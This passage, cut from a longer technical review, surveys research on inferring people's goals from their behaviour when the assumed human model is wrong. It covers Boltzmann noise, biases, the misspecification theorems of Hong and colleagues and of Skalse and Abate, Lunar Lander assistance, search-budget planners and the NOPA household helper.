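| Average | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 71.9 |

The largest losses come from noise that the training behaviour did not contain. A planner trained on optimal demonstrators recovered 87.3% of the reward from optimal demonstrators but only 8.5% from Boltzmann ones. It had learned to give poor actions very little probability, so when a noisy demonstrator takes one, the inference step can improve the match only by changing the rewards until that action looks good.

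Training a planner on noisy behaviour when the demonstrators had no noise did much less harm than the opposite mistake. On the six demonstrators without noise, a planner trained on Boltzmann behaviour averaged 74.6%, 12 points below one trained on optimal behaviour. On the six noisy demonstrators, it averaged 84.8%, 37 points above the planner trained on optimal behaviour.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) explain this asymmetry in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. If a person's choice is worse than the best one by Δ, a Boltzmann observer gives that choice a probability of at most exp(−βΔ) under the true reward. So the true reward becomes exponentially less likely as β rises. If Alice wants the café but goes into the doughnut shop by mistake, the evidence favours doughnuts by about 3 to 1 for an observer with β = 1 and 22,000 to 1 for one with β = 10.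 If she walks past, as she should, even the observer with β = 1 favours the café. An observer that assumes too much noise is therefore less sure than it could be, while one that assumes too little can become almost certain of the wrong goal.

Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise designers to err towards a low β when they can't estimate it well. Estimating it may not take much data. In their gridworlds, they asked the simulated person for five responses under each of four known reward functions and fitted β to the answers. Inference with the fitted β worked about as well as with the true β, and much better than with a default of 1 when the person was very noisy. Fitting β also helped when the person had systematic biases, both in simulation and in a study with real people. Collecting twenty responses is much more practical than collecting the 7,000 complete policies behind each of Shah and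 colleagues' learned planners, although the responses are used only to estimate how noisy a person is.

Unmodelled noise did not always do serious damage. The planner trained on optimal behaviour still recovered 86.7% from the noisy underconfident demonstrator, compared with 7.0% from the noisy overconfident one. Shah and colleagues do not explain the difference, but it may come from the Boltzmann rule, under which a demonstrator takes an action less often the more it expects to lose by it. An underconfident demonstrator seldom steps off a good square because it expects that getting back may take several attempts, while an overconfident one expects to get straight back and wanders more. The same β can produce very different amounts of noise in people with different beliefs.

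### Why most biases cost so little

Without noise, most of the biases made little difference. The planner trained on optimal behaviour scored between 86 and 88% on every noise-free demonstrator except the myopic one. Its average across all six noise-free demonstrators was 86.6%, the same as when training on each demonstrator's own behaviour. The exact planner shows the effect of bias more clearly because it has no learned network to add errors. It lost two points or less on four of the five biases and about 11 points on myopia.

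Much of this comes from how the experiment measures success. Shah said in an interview with Filan (2020) that success mostly depended on identifying the square with the highest reward. An overconfident demonstrator takes a foolish route to that square but stays once it arrives, so an observer who misunderstands the route can still identify the square. Randomly generated grids may also have rarely contained temptations strong enough to hold a naive demonstrator, in which case the experiment shows little about how much ignoring that bias harms inference.

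The observer also receives the demonstrator's whole policy, meaning what the demonstrator would do from every square. A myopic person who starts near a small reward never walks to a large one far away, but their policy includes what they would do if they started beside the large one. An observer of a real person usually has only the path that person took.

When noise and bias occurred together, the bias lowered recovery more than the noise did. Boltzmann behaviour has the right kind of noise for the noisy naive and noisy sophisticated demonstrators, but it lacks their hyperbolic discounting. The planner trained on it recovered 77.3% and 74.5% from them, while planners trained on the demonstrators themselves recovered 98.5% and 98.8%. The results therefore do not justify modelling only the noise.

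### Biases that reveal the goal

Chan and colleagues found that ignoring bias hurt inference much more, and that knowing the bias helped more. Their main experiments used 20 small random MDPs, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. They computed the exact posterior and scored it by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function. Because the inference was exact, errors from a learned planner could not affect the result.

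When the observer knew the bias, every type tested except a model of loss aversion had at least one strength at which the behaviour revealed more than rational behaviour did. With 30 steps of behaviour, strong optimism revealed the most.

One of their gridworlds shows how this can happen. A person on a frozen lake can walk to a small reward nearby or go around a hole to a larger one. A rational person makes the detour whether or not the small reward is worth anything, so their route gives no information about its value. Someone who plans only five steps ahead takes the small reward if it is worth 1 and makes the detour if it is worth nothing.

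Noise can be informative for a similar reason. Chan and colleagues measure the information in a policy by how much it reduces uncertainty about the reward function, and prove that a Boltzmann policy can exactly identify the reward in cases where a rational policy reveals nothing. For example, suppose one action is worth 0 and another is worth 1, 2 or 3. A rational person always chooses the second action. A Boltzmann person with β = 1 chooses it 73%, 88% or 95% of the time, so someone who observes enough choices can work out its value. Shah and colleagues' inference method gets such probabilities directly, as part of the policy. This probably helps explain why planners trained on the same kind of demonstrator recovered more from the noisy ones (92.5% on average) than from the others (86.6%).

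All this depends on interpreting the behaviour correctly. Across the random MDPs, the damage from wrongly assuming Boltzmann behaviour was far larger than the differences between correctly modelled biases. Getting the form of a bias wrong did less harm than assuming Boltzmann behaviour. When Chan and colleagues simulated people who ignored all rewards beyond a fixed number of steps, but modelled them as steeply discounting later rewards, the inferences were still much better than with the Boltzmann model.

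The two experiments reach such different conclusions about bias partly because they measure different things. Log loss heavily penalises a confident mistake about any part of the reward function, even one that would never change what a helper does. Shah and colleagues' score is unaffected by most mistakes as long as the best square still ranks first. A helper with one simple job may be able to tolerate a wrong model of bias. A helper that has to weigh several of a person's wishes against each other needs to know how much each is worth, which makes it closer to Chan and colleagues' case.

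### Precision and robustness

Shah and colleagues found that learning the demonstrator's planning worked better than assuming the wrong kind of planning, but they concluded that the loss from using a neural network as the planner was much larger than this benefit. On optimal demonstrators, the exact planner recovered 98.1% and the learned one 86.9%. Part of the loss probably came from running only ten rounds of value iteration. Shah told Filan that this kind of network can represent perfect planning only if its horizon is long enough, and that he thought his network's horizon was too short.

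"Dwarfed" looks too strong for the numbers. Learning from the demonstrator's own behaviour raised the average by about 10 points over the better of the two fixed assumptions, while switching from exact to learned planning lowered performance by about 11 points on optimal demonstrators. The exact planner was precise only when its assumption was nearly true. It recovered 8.7% from Boltzmann demonstrators, and its overall average was 18 points below that of planners trained on the right demonstrator.

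An exact planner that allowed for Boltzmann noise would have been a fairer comparison. Shah told Filan that someone who assumed Boltzmann behaviour would do better without a learned planner, but the paper does not report a score for this. By the time of the interview, he mostly agreed that the essential requirements for a human model are to give every action a reasonable probability and to make better actions more likely. A Boltzmann model meets both. He still expected it to go wrong when people make the same mistake repeatedly, because the model would treat the mistake as evidence of what they wanted.

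### Direct inference on the same grids

Schwarzer and colleagues returned to these grids in the 2026 version of their paper, adapting Supervised Reward Inference to take a complete policy as input. For each square, the network receives the probability of every action, whether the square is a wall, and its position. It outputs rewards for the whole map at once. They trained it on 5,000 tasks, used another 2,000 to choose the best version of the network, and tested it on 1,000. They also reran the older methods, reusing the original code where they could.

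The direct method scored near the maximum for every kind of demonstrator, and it matched or beat the learned planner of Shah and colleagues in every condition. So the imprecision in the 2019 experiment came from learning a planner and then inverting it, and could be avoided while still learning from data. The direct method is trained to reduce errors in the reward itself, while the planner is trained only to predict actions, which doesn't ensure that inverting it gives the right reward.

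A drawback of direct inference is that it needs tasks with known rewards, unlike the version of the older method that starts from optimal planning. It also produces no separate model of how the person plans, so designers can't examine such a model or use it to predict what the person will do next.

Schwarzer and colleagues trained and tested each network on the same kind of demonstrator, so they improved on the results for a matched population but did not show what happens when the populations differ. A direct network trained only on optimal demonstrators has no built-in way to recognise a Boltzmann one, and nobody has reported whether it would do better than 8.5%.

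### The combinations left untested

With twelve kinds of demonstrator, there are 132 ways to train on one kind and test on another. Shah and colleagues report 22 of them, all with a planner trained on optimal or Boltzmann behaviour. Their table does not show, for example, how a planner trained on naive demonstrators would interpret overconfident ones. They also did not train a planner on a mixture of kinds, which a designer who did not know the users in advance would probably try first. They suggest meta-learning a prior over planners as future work.

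A mixture might do better on these grids than it would with real people. The network receives the whole policy, so it could easily distinguish a noisy demonstrator from a noise-free one by checking whether the action probabilities were graded or nearly all 0 or 1, and then interpret the behaviour accordingly. A network that has only seen a real person take six steps doesn't have these probabilities, and an odd step could be a slip, a bias or a sign of a different goal.

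The experiment also used no real people. Each simulated demonstrator kept exactly the same bias across 8,000 grids, which real people may not do. No volunteer can state what they would do from every open square of 7,000 maps.

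## Ten people playing Lunar Lander: how far a wrong human model misleads

In the gridworld experiment, the largest losses came from human models of the wrong kind. Designers who study their users can build a better model, but it will still be slightly wrong. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether a nearly right human model leads to a nearly right inferred goal. They proved a pessimistic theorem and an optimistic one, then ran tests with simulated players and with a model of ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a falling spacecraft onto a landing pad.

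### Measuring the two errors

Hong and colleagues describe a goal by a list of numbers θ, called the reward parameters. In Lunar Lander, θ is a single number, the horizontal position of the landing pad. The person's real policy is π* and the assumed human model is π̃. The observer picks the parameters θ̃ that make the recorded actions most probable under π̃. The reward error is ‖θ̃ − θ*‖², the squared distance between the inferred parameters θ̃ and the true parameters θ*.

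The error in the human model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies:

KL(π* ‖ π̃) = Σ π*(a | s) log [π*(a | s) / π̃(a | s)]

The divergence is zero if the policies agree, and large if the person often does things to which the model assigns a low probability. Suppose someone steers left 60% of the time and right otherwise. A model that assigns left a probability of 50% has a divergence of 0.02, and one that assigns it 1% has a divergence of 2.1.

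### How a tiny model error can ruin the inference

The pessimistic theorem covers any problem with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of recorded actions. However small a number ε we choose, there is a possible person whose most likely actions are the recorded ones, and for whom

KL(π* ‖ π̃) < ε in every state and for every θ, but ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² > ½ sup ‖θ − θ′‖²

The supremum on the right is the largest squared distance between any two possible goals. The factor of ½ is slightly too high. If goals run from 0 to 1 and the observer infers 0.5, the squared error cannot exceed 0.25. A factor of ¼ is safe, but the resulting bound is hardly more reassuring.

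In the paper's example, a person chooses a number a between 0 and 1, with reward r(a; θ) = a^θ (1 − a)^(1−θ). People with θ near 1 like high numbers, and people with θ near 0 like low ones. The observer assumes Boltzmann choice with β = 1 and sees the person choose 0.99. (The paper uses 1, where this reward is zero for every θ.) Under the assumed model, the probability density at 0.99 is about 1.57 if θ is near 1 and 0.59 if θ is near 0, so the observer infers that θ is near 1.

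The real person follows the same model, except that if their θ is below 0.001, the density in a tiny window around 0.99 is a billion times higher before rescaling. In that case, the observer's answer is as wrong as it could be. Yet with a window 10⁻¹² wide, the KL divergence is only about 0.01, and a narrower window brings it as close to zero as we like.

However, the person chooses a number inside that window only about once in 1,700 tries. Such a number counts as their most likely choice because the density is highest there. Hong and colleagues required the recorded actions to be the most likely ones to rule out bad luck, but the requirement does not rule it out when actions are continuous. They acknowledge that the data may be unrepresentative, and that the proof places the bias exactly where the recorded actions are. The same construction would fail with six buttons, because the most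 likely button would have a probability of at least one in six, and a model with a tiny KL divergence would have to give it nearly as much.

### When small errors stay small

The optimistic theorem assumes that policies are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. This means that for some c > 0, and for every state, action and pair of parameters,

log π(a | s; θ′) ≤ log π(a | s; θ) + ∇ log π(a | s; θ)ᵀ(θ′ − θ) − (c/2)‖θ′ − θ‖²

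(The paper prints θ − θ′ in the middle term, which must be a slip.) The log probability of an action, plotted against θ, must bend downwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least c. The curve can have only one peak, so once an action starts to become less likely as θ rises, it cannot become more likely again. Hong and colleagues give the example that if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate better will never make them prefer vanilla.

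Under this assumption,

E[‖θ̃ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2/c) E[KL(π*(· | s; θ*) ‖ π̃(· | s; θ*))]

The average on the left is over datasets, and the one on the right is over the states the person visits. With plenty of data, the bound follows from the average log probability that the assumed model gives to the person's actions. This average is highest at θ̃ and lower at θ* by at least (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ*‖². At θ*, it is below the best possible value, which the person's own policy achieves, by exactly the KL divergence. Since the value at θ̃ cannot exceed that best value, the drop from θ̃ to θ* is at most the KL divergence.

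This version of the argument needs only the assumed model to be log-concave, which designers can check. With little data, sampling error adds to the error from the wrong human model. Hong and colleagues exclude sampling error by defining θ* as the estimate the correct model would produce from the same data.

The guarantee weakens as c gets smaller. Suppose chocolate is worth θ and vanilla is worth 0, and people choose by the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. If θ lies between −2 and 2, c is about 0.105, and a divergence of 0.01 limits the expected squared error to 0.19. If θ can be anywhere from −5 to 5, c drops to 0.0066 and the limit rises to 3. This happens because people with strong preferences nearly always choose the same flavor, so their choices reveal little about how strong the preference is.

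Some ordinary behaviour breaks the assumption. In a counterexample from the paper's appendix, a person stands in the middle of a 3-by-3 grid, where going up is worth the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Going up is the best move if θ is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between. People with θ = 1 and θ = 9 are equally likely to go up, while someone with θ = 5 would rather go elsewhere. An observer who sees the person go up can explain it equally well by θ = 1 or θ = 9, and a tiny error in the human model can determine which one the observer infers. Hong and colleagues present this as an exception, but something similar happens whenever two goals share the first part of a route, which is common in goal inference.

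### Simulated players with known biases

Hong and colleagues also bound the KL divergence in terms of the size of particular biases. For false beliefs about where actions lead, the bound is 2|A|R/(1 − γ)² times the largest error in the believed probabilities, where |A| is the number of actions and R is the largest reward. Their gridworlds have five actions, a top reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, so the bound is 75,000 times that error. It goes to zero as the bias does, but it is too loose to be useful for a bias of realistic size, so the experiments are better evidence.

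The three gridworlds measured 8 by 4 squares and contained lava, a distant goal worth 3 and a nearer waypoint worth 1. Moves went astray 30% of the time. The observer had to infer the goal's value, between 1 and 4, and assumed that players were noisily optimal and had correct beliefs. Some simulated players underestimated how often moves went astray, so they headed past the lava for the goal when the waypoint was close and safe. Others were short-sighted and settled for the waypoint.

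With both biases, small divergences came with small reward errors, and the reward error grew less than proportionally as divergence increased. Some of this levelling-off may come from the limited range of answers, since an observer that cannot answer above 4 can overestimate a value of 3 by at most 1. Divergence predicted reward error better than the size of the false belief did, because the same false belief changed behaviour more in one grid than in the others.

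In Lunar Lander, the observer had to choose among 32 possible pad positions after 10,000 observations. Some simulated players misjudged how hard the side thrusters push and failed to reach the pad. The researchers stopped training others early to simulate players still learning the game. The results followed the same pattern.

### The pooled player

For the test with people, Hong and colleagues replaced continuous thrust with a small set of discrete actions and recorded ten volunteers. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, particularly when the pad was off-centre. The researchers pooled the recordings and trained a network to predict the players' actions, a method called behaviour cloning. This clone stood in for the real human, so the observer inferred pad positions only from the clone's behaviour and never directly from the volunteers'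 own play.

The assumed model followed the clone with probability α and a near-optimal player otherwise. As the researchers raised α, both the KL divergence and the reward error fell, with no sign that a small error in the model could cause a very large error in the inferred reward. They also kept the assumed model optimal and moved the demonstrator step by step from optimal play to the clone. Again, the reward error rose and fell with the divergence.

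The result at α = 1 was certain in advance, because there the assumed model is the demonstrator. The intermediate values are more informative, but they test an unusually safe kind of improvement. A mixture gives every action at least α times the clone's probability, so its divergence cannot exceed log(1/α), which is 2.3 at α = 0.1 and 0.69 at α = 0.5. Designers who have never watched people play cannot build such a mixture. Their improvements are more likely to get gravity right while leaving reaction times wrong. Hong and colleagues write that, under their assumptions, refining the human model will steadily improve the inferred reward. Their theorem shows only that the upper limit on the error falls, and the error itself can rise for a while as that happens.

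The clone represents an average player, and the test is fairly good evidence about averages. If designers have recordings of typical users, then a model closer to those recordings should give better inferences about users taken together. It is not evidence about individuals. In any one state, if π̄ is the pooled policy and πᵢ is the policy of player i,

average of KL(πᵢ ‖ π̃) = KL(π̄ ‖ π̃) + average of KL(πᵢ ‖ π̄)

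Hong and colleagues measured only the first term on the right. The other term is how much the players differ from one another, and no single model of the average player can reduce it. If half the players always steer left and half always steer right, a model that gives each direction 50% matches the pool perfectly but has a divergence of 0.69 from every player.

Correcting for the average can also increase the error for an unusual player. Suppose nine players come down 0.2 short of the pad and a tenth overshoots it by 0.2. The average player is 0.16 short, so an observer that corrects for this adds 0.16 to the position where each player comes down. Its error falls from 0.2 to 0.04 for the nine and rises from 0.2 to 0.36 for the tenth. The mean squared error across all ten still drops, from 0.04 to about 0.014.

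### Which wrong models leave the goal intact

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) asked exactly how a person may depart from the assumed model before the inferred reward becomes unsound. (Inverse reinforcement learning is the usual technical name for reward inference.) Their observer has unlimited data and finds a reward function that explains the person's whole policy. They call an inference sound if the inferred reward has the same best policies as the true one or, more strictly, if it ranks all policies in the same order.

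| Assumed human model | Departures that keep the best policies the same | Departures that keep the whole ranking the same |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A different β only |
| Maximum causal entropy (the person also values being unpredictable) | No simple description | A different weight on unpredictability only |

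A Boltzmann observer used only to find the best policies can therefore handle someone who knows the best plan but slips at random a tenth of the time, though someone whose most frequent choice is a mistake is a problem however much data there is. Schwarzer and colleagues summarise this work as showing that a wrong human model almost always gives a wrong reward. That summary is fair for the optimal model but too strong for the Boltzmann one.

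None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of where actions lead. That result counts even a slightly wrong ranking of policies as a failure, so in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) replace the pass-or-fail standard with a distance. They remove the parts of each reward function that cannot affect the ranking, scale what remains to the same size, and measure how far apart the results are. The distance is 0 for identical rankings, 1 for opposite ones and about 0.5 for unrelated ones. Even by this measure, an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor can leave the inferred reward about as far from the true reward as an unrelated one.

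Suppose a person can go to a destination directly or through a park, with an extra reward of 900 for entering the park and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. If the person's discount factor is 0.9, these cancel exactly (900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0), so the person behaves as if neither existed. An observer that assumes a factor of 0.89 calculates a net reward of 10 for the park (900 − 0.89 × 1,000), which changes the route it considers better. But because the person behaves the same with or without the extra reward and penalty, the observer infers the same reward function in both cases and must be wrong in at least one. With larger rewards and penalties, a smaller error in the discount factor would cause the same conflict.

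False beliefs about slipping cause the same problem. Suppose a step to the right is equally likely to land on any of the three squares on that side (straight across or diagonal). One person gets 1 for every such move, while another gets −1 for moving straight right and 2 for either diagonal. Both average 1 per step, so they act alike. But on dry ground, where every step goes straight, the first person still gains 1 by stepping right and the second loses 1.

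### Why the two sides disagree

Both sets of theorems can be true because they allow different goals. Skalse and Abate's analysis covers the worst case, in which a single awkward pair of reward functions can rule out a guarantee. They note that restricting the possible rewards might remove such pairs, and few people have rewards of 900 and −1,000 that happen to cancel. Log-concavity is one such restriction. If two goals produce identical behaviour, the log probability cannot have a single peak, so no positive c exists. Hong and colleagues' experiments also had only one unknown number, so no second reward could cancel the first. Skalse and Abate object that nobody has shown log-concavity to hold in typical problems, and the example of a shared route supports their objection.

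The two sides also disagree about what counts as a large error. If an observer assumes β = 1 for a person whose β is 3, it can explain the behaviour exactly by tripling every reward. This leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so Skalse and Abate would count no error, but the squared distance may be huge. Conversely, if one person prefers tea to coffee by 0.01 and another prefers coffee to tea by the same amount, the squared distance between their rewards is tiny, but they rank the drinks in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues chose squared distance because they did not want to assume where a system would use the inferred reward, and some environments magnify small disagreements. Their choice is sensible for the position of a landing pad, where a small error matters little, but the ranking matters more when a person has several competing wishes.

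An observer could tell some of the awkward pairs apart by choosing the conditions in which a person demonstrates a task, as in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026). Watching the two walkers on dry ground as well as slippery ground would distinguish them immediately. The method first cycles through the available conditions, then picks whichever should reveal most about the remaining uncertainty. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods it was compared with. If the human model is wrong, for instance about the level of noise, the theoretical guarantees still hold with an extra error proportional to how suboptimal the person is, so they are more useful for a slightly careless person than for a strongly biased one.

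*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also allows for a wrong model, but it bounds only the fitted model's error in reproducing the person's behaviour. As in the gridworld experiment, the inferred reward can still be wrong when that error is small.

### Learning what players believe about the physics

Four years before Hong and colleagues' study, Reddy and colleagues had helped real people play Lunar Lander, one at a time. They assumed that people play sensibly, with some noise, given the physics they believe in. Their method first records a player's actions on tasks with known goals, then searches for the physics that would make those actions close to optimal. It needs several tasks because a belief that every button leads straight to the target would explain any actions on a single task.

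The system then uses the learned physics to work out where the player expected each button press to take the lander, and carries out whichever action comes closest to that under the real physics. The only goal it infers is the next position and speed the player has in mind, so it does not need to know where the player wants to land.

Twelve people played 45 rounds with this help and 45 without it, in varying order. The learned physics ran more slowly than the real game, which is consistent with players underestimating gravity. With help, players landed successfully far more often and crashed far less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions was 2.75 without help and 5.25 with it.

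The study also offers some evidence on whether an average model can represent individual players. Players who had the help first had no recordings of their own yet, so Reddy and colleagues trained each player's assistant on the pooled recordings of earlier players. They later fitted a model to that player's recordings alone and confirmed that it matched the pooled model. For this one belief, in a small group with an average age of 24, the pooled model seems to have suited everyone. The check was coarse, because the method chose among 100 sampled settings of the physics and only the game speed made much difference.

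It is less clear how much of the improvement came from understanding the players. The help reduced the lander's average speed by 30%, and beginners might do better with any assistant that slowed the game down, but the study didn't test this. Reddy and colleagues also tested whether learned beliefs lead to better reward inference, but only with simulated users, whose controls they had scrambled. Standard reward inference failed on these users but recovered accurate rewards when given the learned beliefs.

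## People who plan only part of the way: puzzles and household help

The Lunar Lander players misjudged the physics of their game. People can also fail when they know exactly how a situation works, because they start to act before they have a complete plan. A person with a limited search budget may want a distant reward very much and set off towards it without having found a route that works, whereas a myopic person ignores distant rewards.

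Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, point out that Boltzmann noise cannot represent partial planning. It makes an action's probability depend on how good the action is, but not on how hard that is to work out. In their example, a walker in a maze prefers an orange star to a blue one. When the route to the orange star becomes harder to find, but not longer, the walker goes to the blue star instead. A model that assumes Boltzmann noise predicts the same behaviour in both mazes, so it can explain the difference only as chance or as a change in what the walker wants.

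### Searching, acting and searching again

The simulated people that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built plan in instalments. One of the main tests was a puzzle called Doors, Keys & Gems, in which someone walks through a maze to collect one of three gems. Locked doors may stand in the way, and each key works only once. The simulated person repeats four steps:

1. Draw a search budget at random. It averages 38 states, and very small and very large budgets are rare.
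2. Search. Each state s gets a score f(s) = c(s) + h(s), where c(s) is the number of steps needed to reach it and h(s) is a rough guess at how many remain. The person considers s next with probability proportional to exp(−f(s)/γ), so promising states usually come first. A larger γ makes the search more haphazard.
3. Stop on finding the goal or using up the budget. The resulting partial plan leads to the last state considered.
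4. Follow the plan without further thought until it runs out or something unexpected happens, then go back to step 1.

Most of the serious mistakes come from h, which ignores doors when measuring distance. Getting through a locked door therefore looks like good progress. A short search may end with a plan to use a key on that door, when a longer search would have found a second door behind it.

The observer tracks many hypotheses, 30 for each gem in the puzzle below. Each combines a goal with a partial plan the person might be following. After every move, the observer compares the person's position with the one each hypothesis predicted, and reduces the weight of those that were wrong. If a plan has run out, the observer extends it with the same limited search. When a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, it copies those and drops the weak ones. It also tries replacements, such as a goal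 close to where the person is now, or a new plan from the point where an old one went wrong. The probability that a gem is the person's goal is the total weight of the hypotheses with that goal.

This takes little computation, because the observer never plans further ahead than the person would. On Doors, Keys & Gems, the observer examined about 2,100 states per problem. A Boltzmann observer has to calculate how good every state is, and it still had no usable answer after examining 250,000 of them.

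### A key spent on the wrong door

In the puzzle mentioned earlier, the person who wastes their first key wants a blue gem. They walk past the door to a red gem, and at step 21 they open the first door in front of the blue gem. After that, they cannot reach any gem.

The search-budget observer treated all three gems as possible when the person picked up the key. It dropped the red gem once the person had passed its door. It settled on blue at step 19, when the person turned towards the blue gem's door, and kept that answer after the mistake.

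Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ran two other observers on the same moves, both of which assume that people plan all the way to the goal. They gave the first, a Boltzmann observer, an advantage by letting it calculate values for exactly the states that appeared in the test. It still rated red the most likely gem after the person had opened the wrong door, and its estimates then stopped changing. When no gem can be reached, every action has the same value whichever gem the person wants, so later moves provide no evidence about the goal. The second observer compares the person's route with the shortest route to each gem and assumes that the person can always still finish. At step 21 it returned to a probability of one third for each gem, although it had already ruled out red.

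A made-up example shows where the difference comes from. Suppose that 30% of people who want the blue gem waste the key this way, compared with 1% of people who want each of the other two. Then the wasted key raises the probability of blue from 33% to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.01 + 0.01), or 94%. An observer that assumes full planning gives the mistake a probability of about 1% under all three goals, so its probability for blue stays at about 33%.

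Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, showed a similar dead end to 18 people. The participants recognised the red gem behind the doors as the goal as soon as the first door opened, even though they knew it was now out of reach. The search-budget observer also inferred that the red gem was the goal. The Boltzmann observer's estimate shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one the person being observed could reach without keys. A helper acting on that inference would bring the wrong gem.

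Planning mistakes are not always so damaging to a Boltzmann observer. In a second puzzle, where the simulated person stacks lettered blocks to spell a word, its inferences about short-sighted plans closely matched those of human judges. Alanqary and colleagues suggest that these mistakes took only one or two moves to undo and so looked like ordinary slips. The observer did worse when the person misremembered the goal. After someone had stacked "paer", it rated "reap" as more likely than "pear" because "reap" took fewer moves from there. A search budget alone would not cover that error either, so Alanqary and colleagues added misspelled goals and random slips to the human model.

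### Agreeing with observers and being right about actors

Much of the evidence for search-budget models comes from comparing their inferences with those of human observers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked eight people (five, according to the supplement) to guess the goal at intervals along ten routes, six of them poor or failed. The model's probabilities correlated with the average guesses at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the Boltzmann observer. Alanqary and colleagues got 0.87 over 16 gem routes, after choosing the model's settings to maximize the correlation.

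These correlations show that people expect others to plan in stages, but not that people actually do, because the researchers chose the routes to display particular mistakes and there was no human player whose goal could be recovered. If an observer misread actors in exactly the same ways as the human judges, its judgments would correlate perfectly with theirs and still be wrong about the actors.

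The accuracy results are less favorable. The table shows the percentage of problems in which each observer ranked the true gem first. It covers poor routes in Doors, Keys & Gems, produced by the same kind of simulated person that the search-budget observer assumes.

| Observer | A quarter of the way | Halfway | Three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search budget | 75 | 75 | 70 |
| Boltzmann, given the test states | 40 | 55 | 75 |
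| Shortest-route comparison | 90 | 70 | 83 |

The shortest-route observer, which was no use in the dead end, beat the search-budget observer at two of the three points, even though the search-budget observer had the right human model. The shortest-route observer needed more computation, however, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that its probabilities may be poorly calibrated. They also note that most of their puzzles do not allow irreversible failures, which their model handles best. Modeling a planning limit may therefore add little to average accuracy but still determine whether a helper understands someone who is stuck.

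To test the search-budget observer on real people, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave five volunteers a goal in each of 15 gem mazes and 15 word problems. Three quarters of the way through, the observer identified the right gem 79% of the time and the right word 73% of the time, compared with 73% and 87% on its own simulated people. Its accuracy held up on the mazes but fell 14 percentage points on the word problems, where guessing would be right 20% of the time.

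That is useful evidence that the model works on people, but it does not show that the model is needed to infer their goals, because the paper reports no score for a Boltzmann observer on the volunteers' moves. The program also saved a volunteer's moves only after the volunteer reached the goal, so the data probably contain no cases where a volunteer got permanently stuck. It is still unknown whether the model can recognise what a real player wanted after the player wasted their last key.

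### How far ahead people look

In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) directly studied how people plan their own actions. They had 302 people play unfamiliar board games against each other, mostly variants of noughts and crosses with different board sizes and rules. No one played the same game twice, and the study recorded 9,892 moves in 1,808 matches.

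The model that best predicted these moves looks one step ahead. It rates each possible move by how much it advances the player's own line and blocks the opponent's, then chooses with some randomness. It gave the moves people made about 1.7 times the probability that an expert model did, and about twice the probability under random play (geometric means). The expert model searches about five moves deep but also evaluates positions in a more sophisticated way, so the difference is not due to depth alone. In a mixture of the three models, the one-step model received more than half the weight for 243 of the 302 players.

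Another 314 people watched recordings and predicted the next move, and the one-step model was also closest to their predictions. In these games, the same model therefore describes both how novices act and how observers expect them to act. It was unclear from the gem puzzles whether one model could describe both.

The evidence does not support making every simulated person look one step ahead. Collins and colleagues found that deeper search fitted about as well late in a game, when fewer moves remain to consider. The one-step model also did badly on some games where completing a line loses. Search budgets are hard to transfer between tasks. On an empty ten-by-ten board, looking one step ahead means considering 100 positions, more than twice the average budget in the gem puzzles.

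Planning budgets also differ between people. Jacob and colleagues estimate both a person's budget and their goals from behaviour. A search 20 steps deep passes through every smaller depth, so one run gives predictions for all budgets up to 20. In chess games between people, the inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per move. A simulated population with one fixed budget would leave out most of this variation.

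Allowing for each person's planning budget helped much more with simulated people than with real ones. Jacob and colleagues' model predicted 44% of the actions of simulated maze walkers with budgets from 1 to 20, against 20% for a Boltzmann model. In chess, it predicted 44.2% of human moves, against 43.6% for a model that gave every player the same budget. A large improvement is harder to achieve in chess because the rival model also searches and every player's goal is known. But the maze walkers also followed the model's own equations, which human players don't.

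### A helper in a simulated home

A maze with three gems has few goals to track. *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) applied the same approach to household chores in simulated apartments. In an earlier test, Watch-And-Help, a helper watched a recording of a resident doing a chore and then helped with it. In the online version, the helper has to work out the goal while helping.

Each goal specifies which objects should end up where, and how many of each. Of the 661 possible goals, 315 involve putting three to seven items in the dishwasher, 315 involve stocking the fridge, and the rest involve setting a table, preparing a meal or fetching snacks.

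A built-in planner controls the resident. *Building Cooperative Embodied Agents Modularly with Large Language Models* (2023) describes its two levels. The upper level uses tree search to choose the next subgoal, such as getting a plate. The search tries many possible continuations and favours those that turn out well. The lower level works backwards from the subgoal to the actions it requires. The number and length of the trial continuations limit how well the resident plans.

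Puig and colleagues trained a network on 6,000 episodes of this resident working alone. The network proposes likely goals based on the apartment's initial and current states. Their helper, NOPA, draws 20 proposed goals and uses the built-in planner to predict what the resident would do next under each one. NOPA drops a goal if the resident does something outside the plan predicted for it. It draws 20 more goals when none are left or after 15 steps.

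NOPA then chooses what to do by scoring possible subgoals. Leaving aside a penalty for making a mess, the score is

V = p × (steps saved) − (steps the helper needs)

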